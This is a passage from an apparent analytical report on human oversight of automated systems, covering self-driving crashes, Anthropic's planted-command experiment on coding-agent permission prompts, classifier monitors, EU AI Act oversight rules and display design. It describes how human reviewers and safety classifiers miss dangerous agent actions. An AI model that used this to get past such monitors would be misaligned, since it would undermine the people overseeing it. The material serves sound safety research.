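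The researchers concluded that these drivers had not understood that they needed to act, because the car had driven faultlessly for half an hour and they expected it to deal with the obstacle. With so few drivers, the true rate could plausibly lie between 19 and 39 per cent. The figure also combines the two objects, and driving over a garbage bag isn't always a mistake. Still, the result undermines the common remedy of monitoring whether drivers are watching the road, because such a system would have rated these drivers as attentive.

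*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found a milder form of the same problem in a simulator. Drivers who supervised an automatic system made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than those who drove manually.

Drivers can respond well to a clear request to take over. In similar test-track experiments, nobody crashed when the car issued a takeover request before the same event. But the car has to detect its limit in time to issue that request.

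### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph with a safety driver behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

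| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The driver looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a bend, and an attentive driver could see her |
| 1.2 | The car recognises an emergency and holds back its brakes for one second |
| About 1 | The driver looks up |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
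| 0.02 | The driver starts to steer |

The driver had been streaming a television show and had looked down for 34 per cent of the time the vehicle was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding, and that she could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. These findings support having a watchful operator, but even an attentive one would have had little time to react. A driver who first saw the pedestrian after the bend would have had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds to stop before reaching the pedestrian.

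The NTSB also found that Uber's design depended heavily on the driver. The software could not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, though Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and its drivers had reported such crossings. Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. Uber designed the software to hold back the brakes to avoid needless emergency stops, assuming the driver would act, but the software did not alert the driver when it did so. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Simulations by Volvo, which built the car, suggest that the factory system might have prevented the crash or reduced its force.

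About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It filmed its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings. The NTSB counted these failings among the contributing causes, and it described the driver's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. Elish opens her paper with this driver, who at the time faced possible manslaughter charges. The driver was partly at fault because she broke the rules by watching a show. But Uber had removed several other protections and left one person to make up for all of them.

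### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

People who supervise a coding agent can take as long as they like over each command, so they should do better than drivers. Anthropic tested this in the experiment it published in August 2026. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it called a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

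Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the command. Auto mode's classifier, which reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent). The published figures give the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline fits approval fatigue, but it could also reflect a reasonable inference, because someone who has approved 50 harmless commands has good grounds to expect the next one to be harmless. The effect on safety is the same either way.

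The experiment has important limits. The testers worked in a specially built environment, not on their own projects, so a mistake would have done them no harm. A developer whose own database was at stake might read more carefully. But the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also makes the product that did better, and its article doesn't say how many different commands the researchers used. If they used only a few, the 89 per cent measures only how the classifier handles those. It did worse in Anthropic's earlier tests, where it missed 17 per cent of real overeager actions. Even so, the gap of 800 to 6 is too large for these limits to explain entirely.

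Figures from actual use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if 99 per cent of commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent. The stronger evidence is that many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62 per cent of users have used that setting or turned off prompts for shell commands.

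### What is left for the operator to catch

A good shield makes the operator's job harder by removing most of the dangers that would have kept the operator alert. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 dangerous actions. An attentive operator who catches 90 per cent of them misses 100. If the designers add a shield that catches 98 per cent, only 20 reach the operator. The operator, who now rarely sees a dangerous action, catches only 13.6 per cent of those 20, the same rate as the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

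| Safeguards | Reach the operator | Operator catches | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive operator (90%), no shield | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Shield (98%), no operator | – | – | 20 |
| Shield (98%), inattentive operator (13.6%) | 20 | about 3 | about 17 |
| Shield (80%), inattentive operator (13.6%) | 200 | about 27 | about 173 |

With the 98 per cent shield, the outcome is much better than before, but the operator prevents only three harmful actions. The designers could prevent the same three by improving the shield to 98.3 per cent.

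Adding a shield can let more dangerous actions through if it makes the operator less attentive. An attentive operator working alone who catches 90 per cent of 1,000 dangerous actions misses 100. If the operator's catch rate falls to 13.6 per cent when a shield is added, and the shield catches 80 per cent, 173 get through. The shield would have to catch more than about 88 per cent to make up for the operator's decline. Nobody has shown that adding a shield causes a drop that large, but the NTSB notes that people in general detect failures less well in systems that rarely fail.

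The operator may contribute even less, because the calculation assumes that operators catch the shield's mistakes as often as they catch other dangers. The testers in Anthropic's experiment did worse on the classifier's mistakes, catching only 6 of the 116 commands it let through, or about 5 per cent. At that rate, the operator would catch one of the 20 remaining dangers. The sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from 2 to 11 per cent, but the result suggests that commands that fool the classifier tend to fool people too.

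The labour is out of proportion to the benefit. If the 1,000 dangerous proposals are spread over a million actions, the operator still has to review about 999,000 actions to catch three. At five seconds each, that takes nearly 1,400 hours. The review may be worth that time if one of the three would cause a catastrophe. Otherwise, the designers would do better to spend the time improving the shield.

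### Keeping operators alert

Defenders of human intervention argue that organisations can help operators do better, though few claim that an untrained person can watch a screen all day. The evidence is stronger for some of their remedies than for others.

Training has its best record in aviation. According to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, airlines have learned from past disasters to teach pilots how their automatic systems work and fail, and to encourage them to fly by hand now and then. Bainbridge similarly recommended a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice in a simulator. She warned that simulators can't reproduce unknown faults, so operators should practise general strategies rather than specific responses. Such training should help operators deal with a problem they have already noticed, but it is less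 clear that it helps them notice one. Green cites research in which people kept deferring to automatic systems even after being trained and explicitly told to check, and instructions did not protect the drivers on the test track either.

Shorter shifts and rotation address fatigue directly. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, which is still eight times the half-hour that Bainbridge gives for effective watching. The NTSB welcomed the changes but had no results to judge them by. Going by Anthropic's figures for software agents, rotation could raise the share of dangerous commands caught from 5 per cent to only 17 per cent, even if fresh operators always performed as well as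 the testers did early on. Two operators who each caught 13.6 per cent independently would together catch about 25 per cent.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors among the agent's proposals to check whether the operator catches them. An operator who misses too many would take a break or get more training. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors can measure attention without any danger. Ten planted commands would be enough to expose a serious lapse, since an operator who catches 90 per cent would stop nine on average, and one who catches 13.6 per cent would stop one or two. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether regular tests keep people alert. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a computer fail more often just to hold the operator's attention, because the operator would stop trusting it. Planted errors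 could also make operators distrust the agent if they can't tell the planted errors from real ones. If they can, they may learn to spot only the tests. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that an employer could also use the results to monitor and penalise staff.

The most promising remedy is to ask people for fewer but more important decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans but only 3 per cent of its permission prompts. This is good evidence that people engage more with plans, but weak evidence that they catch more dangers, since many may simply prefer a different approach. Asking less often should also slow the decline in attention. If an agent asked only before irreversible actions, and these made up 0.8 per cent of all actions, as in Anthropic's usage study, the user would reach the fiftieth prompt after about 6,250 actions. Nobody has yet repeated the planted-command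 experiment with so few prompts.

### What the EU AI Act asks of operators

European law will soon rely on operators more heavily. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the Act expects those people to be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to intervene and to disregard, override or reverse what the system has done.

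Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

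The list sets out what operators must be able to do, but not how often they must succeed. A stop button and a warning about overreliance would give an operator the means to intervene, but the drivers on the test track had brakes and a warning, and more than a quarter of them still hit the object. Green proposes a stricter rule for governments, under which an agency would have to publish evidence that its planned human oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve the case, before the agency could adopt an algorithm. For a software agent, a planted-command test with the people who will oversee it could provide that evidence before deployment.

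## What a display must show the operator of a robot or vehicle

A planted error can show that an operator missed a danger, but not whether the operator was inattentive or the screen was unclear. If the screen doesn't show an edge, even a rested operator can't react to it. A clear view isn't always enough either. Some of the drivers on the test track could plainly see the obstacle they hit, but nothing showed them that the car would keep driving toward it.

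### Three levels of situation awareness

The engineer Mica Endsley set out the three levels of situation awareness (perception, comprehension and projection) in 1988, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US report on people who work with AI systems, uses this definition. Each level translates into something a display has to show. Suppose the warehouse robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second towards the edge of the dock, 3 metres away, and can slow down by 1.5 metres per second every second:

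| Level | What the operator needs to know | What the screen should show |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is there | An edge 3 m ahead |
| Comprehension | What it means for safety | The robot needs 0.75 m to stop |
| Projection | What happens if nobody acts | The robot reaches the edge in 2 s |

The robot has to start braking half a second before it would reach the edge, which leaves 1.5 seconds to intervene. A plain video image only helps the operator see the scene. The operator still has to estimate the distance, the speed and the braking distance, and if that takes a second, half a second is left for everything else.

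A better screen can save that second, but it can't lengthen the time budget. Drivers in earlier takeover studies needed 2.72 seconds on average, so many people would be too late here even with a perfect display. The robot's speed, as well as the screen's design, therefore determines whether the operator can make a correct decision in time.

### Metres and seconds instead of sensor readings

A learning agent often receives its information in a form that people can't use. In the driving experiments in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), a simulated car's policy takes in 259 numbers at each step and returns two, for steering and acceleration. No operator could find an oncoming car in those numbers in time to brake. The operator's screen instead showed a road with vehicles on it.

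Designers can go further and display a judgement about the surroundings. *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025) tested such high-level indicators. Operators who saw them were quicker to change how much the robot did by itself, had a lower mental workload and were more confident in their understanding of the situation. The faster reactions are the most relevant result for a safeguard. Greater confidence helps only if the operator's understanding is correct.

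A translated picture can also hide the agent's mistakes. If a car's software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, a map drawn from that software's output will show an open lane. The National Academies report therefore mentions the value of showing which parts of the raw data the system is taking into account. For a vehicle, designers could put the camera image next to the map and outline every object the software has detected. If the software missed a pedestrian, an operator looking at that part of the image could then see that the pedestrian had no outline.

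Herrmann adds that the operator should be able to tell a sensor fault from a faulty interpretation. A self-parking car may drive onto the soil around a tree because a camera is dirty or because its software doesn't treat the soil as an obstacle. The driver can take over in both cases, but a dirty camera is also a reason to distrust the car's next manoeuvre, while the software fault matters only near trees.

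### Showing the margin to the limit

Ecological interface design is a way of building displays that show a system's limits, so that people don't have to work them out. Designers have applied it to nuclear plants, aircraft and medicine. They start with the system's purpose and the physical laws that constrain it before deciding which instruments to show.

For the warehouse robot, the purpose is to deliver parcels without falling, and the constraint is the braking distance, which a speedometer doesn't show. If the robot can slow by 2 metres per second every second, it needs 25 centimetres to stop from 1 metre per second and 1 metre to stop from 2 metres per second. On a wet floor that halves its braking, these distances double to 50 centimetres and 2 metres. An ecological display would draw the braking distance as a coloured band on the floor in front of the robot. The band grows as the robot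 speeds up, and the robot has to brake before the band touches the edge. The operator can compare two lines on a screen instead of calculating the braking distance from the square of the speed.

The control room at Three Mile Island had no direct indicator of the water level, and the accident there shows what can happen without such a display. It supports showing operators the quantity that matters for safety, but it doesn't show how much faster a robot operator would react to a coloured band.

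The band's accuracy also depends on the braking distance used to draw it. If the designers use the distance for a dry floor, the band on a wet floor is half as long as it should be, so the operator sees a comfortable margin and waits. A number would be equally wrong, but a drawing on the floor may look more like a measurement. The band should therefore lengthen whenever the robot hasn't recently tested its brakes.

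### The agent's intentions and reasons

A margin shows how close the danger is, but not whether the agent is about to avoid it. Agent transparency means making the agent's workings visible to the person who oversees it. A common model of transparency has three levels, which resemble Endsley's: the agent's goals and planned actions, its reasons, and the outcomes it predicts, including how uncertain they are. For the warehouse robot, the display might show "taking parcel to dock 4", "aisle 3 blocked" and "will pass 40 cm from the edge".

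The National Academies report describes an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which people decided whether to follow an agent's recommendations. Showing the agent's reasons increased correct acceptances by 11 per cent and correct rejections by 12 per cent. Adding uncertainty information increased correct acceptances by a further 2 per cent and correct rejections by a further 14 per cent. An operator acting as a safeguard has to reject bad actions, so the uncertainty information was at least as valuable as the reasons. However, judging a recommendation is a slower task than stopping a moving robot.

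Other experiments mostly had similar results. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) is a systematic review that found 17 controlled experiments in safety-critical fields. According to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, transparency typically makes people more accurate at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, and most studies found that people decided faster or just as fast with it. But some studies found no benefit, and in some cases people became less accurate because they agreed with the automatic system too readily, which can happen when a stated reason makes a bad action more convincing.

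In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system that avoids collisions and running aground. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a thesis on the same kind of system, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. Ships are a favourable case for transparent displays because a navigator often has minutes to read a screen.

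The operator of a moving vehicle may not have time to read a long explanation. At 240 words a minute, a 12-word explanation takes 3 seconds to read, longer than the 2-second time budget in the earlier braking example. The National Academies committee believes that people who have to act quickly depend mainly on a live display of what the system is doing, and that explanations mostly help them understand the system better next time. A live screen for a fast robot should therefore show what the robot is about to do as an arrow or a path and keep the reason to a few words. The full explanation can appear after the robot has stopped.

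### Showing what the agent is unsure of

Uncertainty can enter at every level of awareness. The robot's sensors may not have covered part of the floor, its software may be unable to tell an edge from a shadow, and a person nearby may turn left or right. Even if all of this is clear, braking may not work as planned. A single figure such as "82% confident" combines these uncertainties, although they call for different responses. An operator can move the camera to see an unseen patch of floor, but that won't reveal where a person will walk if the person hasn't decided yet.

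Designers can show each kind of uncertainty where it occurs. They can hatch the floor that the sensors haven't covered, put a question mark on an object that the software can't classify, and widen the predicted path where it becomes less certain.

The evidence for such displays is favourable but mixed. The National Academies report reviews an experiment by Kunze and colleagues in which uncertainty information improved people's performance when they took over from an automatic system, but also increased their workload. Several other experiments found that greater transparency did not increase workload. Endsley and Kiris found in 1994 that the format used to show confidence significantly affected how long people took to decide. If an operator has only 2 seconds to respond, a format that improves the decision but delays it by a second may do more harm than good.

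An operator standing next to a robot may not need a screen to tell when it is uncertain. Gu and colleagues suggest that the robot could express uncertainty with a hesitation gesture, which the operator would notice without looking away. They still list the design of transparent interfaces as an open challenge for robots that learn around people.

No display format helps when the agent is confident and wrong. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one may display a narrow, confident path into the work zone. The National Academies committee calls for further research on how to show people that a system is near its limits when the system itself doesn't detect this. Until designers solve this problem, an operator should treat a display of high confidence as weak evidence of safety, especially in places that differ from those where the agent trained.

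### Drawing the path ahead

Projection is the hardest level for an operator to reach unaided, because it requires guessing what the agent will do. Cai and colleagues show the simulated car's predicted path as a line of dots ahead of it, red if the path leads to a collision and green if it is safe, so the operator can step in before the car makes a mistake. When the operator takes over with a game controller, blue dots show where the operator's steering will lead.

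The dots cover ten steps, or one second, and the software redraws them once a second. At 10 metres per second, they form a line 10 metres long. The software computes the line by repeating the agent's current steering and acceleration for all ten steps. It can run these steps in the driving simulator or use a simple formula for the car's motion that treats all other traffic as stationary.

Five university students with driving licences and video game experience took part in the study. They practised until they had completed ten successful runs in a row. During the experiment, they were to intervene only if the predicted path looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted. Cai and colleagues state that the dots significantly reduce the mental burden of anticipating the car's behaviour, but they report no workload ratings from participants, reaction times or comparison of the same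 people with and without the dots. The trained car did well with relatively little human control, but the researchers had also changed how it learned from each intervention, so we can't tell from that result how much the dots contributed.

### What a forecast adds in seconds

The value of a forecast depends on its horizon, H, which is how far ahead it looks. A collision can't appear in the forecast until it is H seconds away. The vehicle needs the last v/(2a) seconds for braking, as in the formula for the time budget. If the software updates the forecast continuously, the operator has at most

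time to respond = H − v/(2a)

With the same brakes as in the earlier example, this gives:

| Speed | Needed for braking | Time left with a 1 s forecast | Time left with a 3 s forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 2.5 s |
| 10 m/s | 1 s | none | 2 s |
| 15 m/s | 1.5 s | none | 1.5 s |
| 20 m/s | 2 s | none | 1 s |

At 10 metres per second, a one-second forecast turns red at the last moment when braking could still prevent the collision. Redrawing it only once a second makes this worse, because a collision that comes within range just after one update doesn't appear until the next. Steering away may take less time than stopping, so the dots can still be useful, but they leave hardly any time for a person to think. In the experiment, 10,000 training steps took about 12 minutes, or 0.7 seconds of real time for every ten steps, so the participants may have had even less than the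 nominal second.

How much the forecast helps depends on when the operator would have noticed the problem without it. Suppose an operator at 10 metres per second sees an obstacle 3 seconds ahead and assumes that the car will brake. Half a second before the brakes have to grip, the operator realises that it won't. A three-second forecast that correctly shows the collision from the start gives the operator 2 seconds to act before the brakes have to grip, instead of half a second. A one-second forecast doesn't help, because it turns red only after the operator has realised that the car won't brake.

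To leave 2.72 seconds for the response at this speed, the forecast would have to extend at least 3.7 seconds ahead. The vehicle's sensors would also have to detect the obstacle from 37 metres away. A forecast cannot include an obstacle still hidden behind a bend.

### What a wrong forecast costs

Longer forecasts are less accurate. If the software assumes that the car ahead will keep its speed, but it slows by 5 metres per second every second, the predicted position is off by 2.5 metres after one second and 22.5 metres after three. With constant braking, the error grows with the square of the time.

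Forecasting by repeating the agent's current action also works badly over longer periods. Suppose a car is steering straight ahead as it approaches a bend. If the software repeats that action for three seconds, the dots leave the road and turn red, even though the agent would have turned in time. To make a useful three-second forecast, the software has to predict each new situation and run the policy on it. This takes more computing, and any errors in the model of the world affect the forecast.

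Forecasts wrongly shown in red lead to needless interventions. At one forecast a second, an operator sees 3,600 an hour. If 1 per cent are wrongly red and the operator reacts to each of these, the operator will intervene needlessly 36 times an hour. Each intervention interrupts the task, and braking hard in traffic can cause a collision. The operator may also learn to ignore red dots.

A forecast that stays green when it should turn red leaves the operator less time to respond. In the 2-second example, dots that turn red 1 second late leave the operator only 1 second, and a 2-second delay leaves none. An operator without a forecast might have become suspicious earlier, so a bad forecast can be worse than no forecast.

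Cai and colleagues tested their method with random errors added to the forecast. In the driving task, it still trained a better agent than the rival methods when the errors were as large as a quarter of the predicted values. This is encouraging for training, but a trained program replaced the human operator, so the test can't show how people react to wrong dots. Random errors are also easier to cope with than the constant assumption that all other traffic is stationary, which will mislead the operator in the same way every time another car pulls out.

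### When to sound an alarm

An operator who is looking elsewhere won't see red dots, so a display also needs sound. The alarm should depend on the time left rather than the distance, because the warning a given distance provides depends on speed. An alarm 2 metres from an edge gives the operator 4 seconds before the fall if the robot is moving at half a metre per second, but only 1 second at 2 metres per second. The alert in the Tempe crash came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to use.

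An earlier alarm gives the operator more time to respond but relies on a longer forecast, so more of the alarms will be false. The operator also needs enough time to check them all. If a robot raises 30 alarms an hour and each takes 10 seconds to check, that robot takes up 5 minutes of the operator's hour. With 12 such robots, the operator would do nothing but check alarms. Alarms can also arrive together, and a robot 4 seconds from the edge could reach it while the operator is still checking another robot's alarm.

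Operators can use old records to choose a better threshold. In Herrmann's pump example, the plant operator can look up past pump failures and check whether a higher threshold would still have produced a warning. For robots, the same check needs recordings of near misses. It works less well for a learning agent, because a change in its policy can create near misses unlike any in the recordings.

Designers can also reduce the number of alarms without changing the threshold by grouping them by cause. A blocked front sensor might trigger separate alarms for missing floor data, an uncertain position and an unclear path. A single message, "front sensor blocked", takes less time to read and shows the operator what to fix.

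### Teaching the operator where the agent fails

The operator can get some of this information before the shift starts. According to the National Academies report, some researchers argue that learning systems need better live displays because the operator's idea of how the system works soon goes out of date. Others reply that people in demanding situations have no attention to spare for judging an AI system, so they should learn about it in briefings beforehand and reviews afterwards. Given the time budget, the live screen should probably show facts about the current situation, and the briefing should cover the policy's general weaknesses.

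A briefing can't cover every state the agent might meet. A policy summary therefore selects a few critical states, in which the choice of action makes a large difference. One way to find them is to compare the agent's own estimates of how much reward each action will bring:

importance of a state = value of the best action − value of the worst action

In the middle of the warehouse floor, the best action might be worth 80 points and the worst 78, a difference of 2. Near the edge, the best action might still be worth 80, but driving on might be worth −900, a difference of 980. A program that ranks states by this difference will show the operator how the robot behaves near the edge. The operator can watch ten 15-second clips in two and a half minutes.

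This measure can fail because it depends on what the agent has already learned. An agent that has never come close to falling may value all actions near the edge about equally. The importance of that state is then close to zero, and the summary leaves out the danger the operator most needs to know about. Designers can add clips of past interventions, near misses and simulated failures to the summary, which do not depend on the agent's estimates.

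A clip of the robot turning away from an edge in time could give the operator too much confidence. Showing successes and failures in similar places would be more useful, since the operator could learn what distinguishes them, such as a wet floor. After each significant change in the agent's policy, someone has to make a new summary of its behavior, or the operator will watch for mistakes the agent no longer makes.

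### Operating from another room

A remote operator sees video that is slightly out of date. With a delay of 0.3 seconds in each direction, a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second is 3 metres past the position shown on the screen. Even if the operator reacts instantly, the vehicle will be 6 metres past that position when the command arrives. The display can partly compensate by outlining the vehicle where it is expected to be when a command sent now would take effect. The outline can account for the vehicle's own motion, but the display cannot yet show a pedestrian who stepped into the road 0.2 seconds ago.

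When a connection fails, the last image may stay on the screen and look like live video of a quiet scene. The display should therefore show how old the image is and make it obvious when the image stops updating. The vehicle also needs the same kind of safe fallback as when no operator answers its call.

Cameras also cut off part of the scene. A camera 1 metre above the floor, with its lowest line of sight 30 degrees below horizontal, can't show any floor closer than 1.7 metres. The edge of the dock therefore disappears from the image just as the robot gets close to it. A view from above, built from earlier sensor readings, can fill the gap as long as nothing has moved since. The display should mark the older parts so that the operator doesn't mistake them for a live image.

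An operator who joins late, such as a remote assistant who switches between driverless taxis, has missed what led up to the problem. Herrmann argues that people shouldn't have to remember a system's previous state to intervene. The screen could first show the robot's task, why it called for help and what it has already tried. A replay of the last 10 seconds at double speed takes 5 seconds, so it suits a robot that has stopped but not one still moving towards danger. The robot should stop before it calls if stopping is safe.

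Herrmann also wants the display to show clearly who is in control before, during and after an intervention. Otherwise an operator may let go of the controls, believing that the robot has taken over again, while the robot is still waiting for a command.

### One screen for the warehouse robot

At 1.5 metres per second, the robot left its operator 1.5 seconds to prevent a fall from 3 metres away. No screen can make that comfortable, so the designers first limit the speed near the edge to 0.6 metres per second. The robot then takes 5 seconds to cover the 3 metres and needs the last 0.2 seconds to brake. After subtracting 0.6 seconds for a remote connection, the operator has 4.2 seconds. The screen for those seconds could look like this:

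| Part of the screen | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Top line | "Robot driving. Parcel to dock 4." |
| Centre | The floor from above, with the edge, people and obstacles |
| In front of the robot | A band for the braking distance and the predicted path for the next 5 seconds, wider where it is less certain |
| Floor that the sensors haven't covered | Hatching |
| Right-hand side | The camera image, with outlines around detected objects and the age of the picture |
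| Below the map | "Reaches edge in 5 s" |
| Bottom corner, always in the same place | A large stop button |

If the predicted path crosses the edge, the path turns red and a single sound plays, but there is no warning if the robot is going to turn in time, however close the edge is. After a stop, the top line reads "Stopped by operator", and the robot doesn't move again until the operator releases it. The operator can steer by hand only after a stop, because stopping takes one press and the robot is safe when it stands still.

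Designers should leave out of the display anything that wouldn't change what the operator does in the next 5 seconds, such as raw distance readings, the reward so far, the probability of each possible action and motor temperature. The battery level should appear only if the robot might not finish its trip. Once the robot has stopped, the operator can read a long explanation of why it chose its route.

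An argument or some evidence supports each part of this screen, but the combination still needs testing. Herrmann noted that no empirical studies had yet derived the requirements for interfaces of this kind. The designers could show operators recordings of the robot approaching the edge, some ending in a fall and most in an ordinary turn, and compare this screen with a plain video image. They would have to count both the falls operators stopped in time and the ordinary turns they interrupted. If both numbers are higher with the new screen, it may only have made operators more cautious, not better at telling a fall from a turn.

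## What a display must show the user of a software agent

The warehouse operator watches one robot, and a camera can show most of what might go wrong. Suppose instead that the owner of an online shop asks a software agent to move the customer records to a new database, remove the duplicates and email everyone about new delivery terms. The agent works on files, accounts and web pages, most of which the owner doesn't have open. A dangerous command can also be harder to recognise than the edge of a dock on a floor plan, because the command that deletes the only copy of the records looks almost the same as the one that deletes a spare copy.

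Software can usually wait, so the limit on oversight is the number of actions rather than braking distance. If the owner has five agents running and each acts every four seconds, they take 75 actions a minute. Reading one minute's actions at five seconds each would take the owner more than six minutes, and the owner also has parcels to pack. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 83 per cent agreed that agents reduced their workload, but 58 per cent found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents.

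*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, reports that people care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. None of the common designs lets a user judge all of this:

| Design | What the user can judge | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt before each action | Whether this command is acceptable by itself | How it fits with the commands before and after it |
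| A plan to approve | Whether the approach matches the request | Choices that come up once work has started |
| A live view with a take-over button | What the agent is doing on the page right now | Other pages, and whatever happened while the user looked away |
| A log or timeline | The order of events and where the time went | Effects that nobody recorded |
| A request only when needed | The one question on the screen | Problems that don't trigger a request |

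### Prompts and plans

Part of the gap between the plans and the single permission requests that Claude Code users reject (39 against 3 per cent in Anthropic's figures) may arise because a plan bundles many decisions together. Suppose a plan contains 16, and the user objects to each with the same 3 per cent probability as to a prompt. The chance of at least one objection is then

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39

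So the gap could arise even if users gave each decision in a plan no more thought than they give a prompt, and we can infer little about attention from the two percentages. This reasoning does not explain the figure, because real plans vary in length and one objection often leads to another.

Rejecting a plan is also easier, since it takes only a sentence of correction before any work has begun, whereas rejecting a command interrupts work in progress. To find out whether people catch more dangers in plans, researchers would have to put the same dangerous step into a plan and into a prompt and count the refusals, much as Anthropic did with prompts alone in its experiment with 1,053 testers.

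The reasons people give for stepping in are a better argument for showing plans. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54 per cent because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34 per cent intervened because of a risky or destructive command. A user can often spot a misunderstanding in a plan before it does any damage.

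However, a plan can't cover cases that nobody foresaw. For example, the shop owner approves "remove duplicates", and an hour later the agent finds two customers with the same name and different phone numbers. The display should therefore keep the approved plan in view and mark each departure from it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegated tasks go wrong, similarly suggests grouping the agent's actions by goal instead of by time, and presenting changes as points where the user can step in.

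Prompts still make sense for the few actions that nobody can undo, provided they show the effect as well as the command. An owner may be unable to judge a line of database code but can judge "Delete 73 of 1,204 customer records, no backup found". The survey offers some support for this. Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not significantly more careful about its actions: 61 per cent of them often approved at least one type of action without close review, against 67 per cent of other developers. But developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines an agent has added and removed, less often approved without close review destructive commands or requests to read passwords and other secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Another possible explanation is that cautious people do both, and all of these answers are self-reports.

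Such prompts help only if people leave them on. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic found that many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

### Watching the agent on a manipulative page

A live view shows the page the agent is working on, usually beside a written account of its steps. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people oversee an agent this way on pages designed to manipulate the visitor. The researchers built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one trick, such as a consent box ticked in advance. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and oversaw Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, on the other eight. When overseeing, they watched a recording of the agent and could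 pause it, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

People avoided ten of the tricks more often when overseeing the agent than when working alone. For four others everyone succeeded both ways, and for two the result got worse. Some of the larger and smaller changes were:

| Trick | Avoided it alone | Avoided it while overseeing |
|---|---|---|
| Consent box ticked in advance | 33% | 80% |
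| Confusingly worded consent question | 45% | 82% |
| Important information made to look irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Misleading claims about what other people chose | 100% | 91% |

Each percentage is based on only about 11 people, so a single row proves little. The overseers also do not account for all of the improvement. In an earlier test without them, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those five, overseers avoided the trick in only 25 to 82 per cent of cases, so an agent does not make a decision safe by handing it to a person.

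The overseers also reported no awareness of manipulation in 66 per cent of tasks, compared with 59 per cent when working alone, because they tended to look only at what the agent had selected. As one put it, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Eight people described switching between the written plan and the live page, and 13 had to guess why the agent had chosen something. The overseers often protected themselves with a crude rule of ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions.

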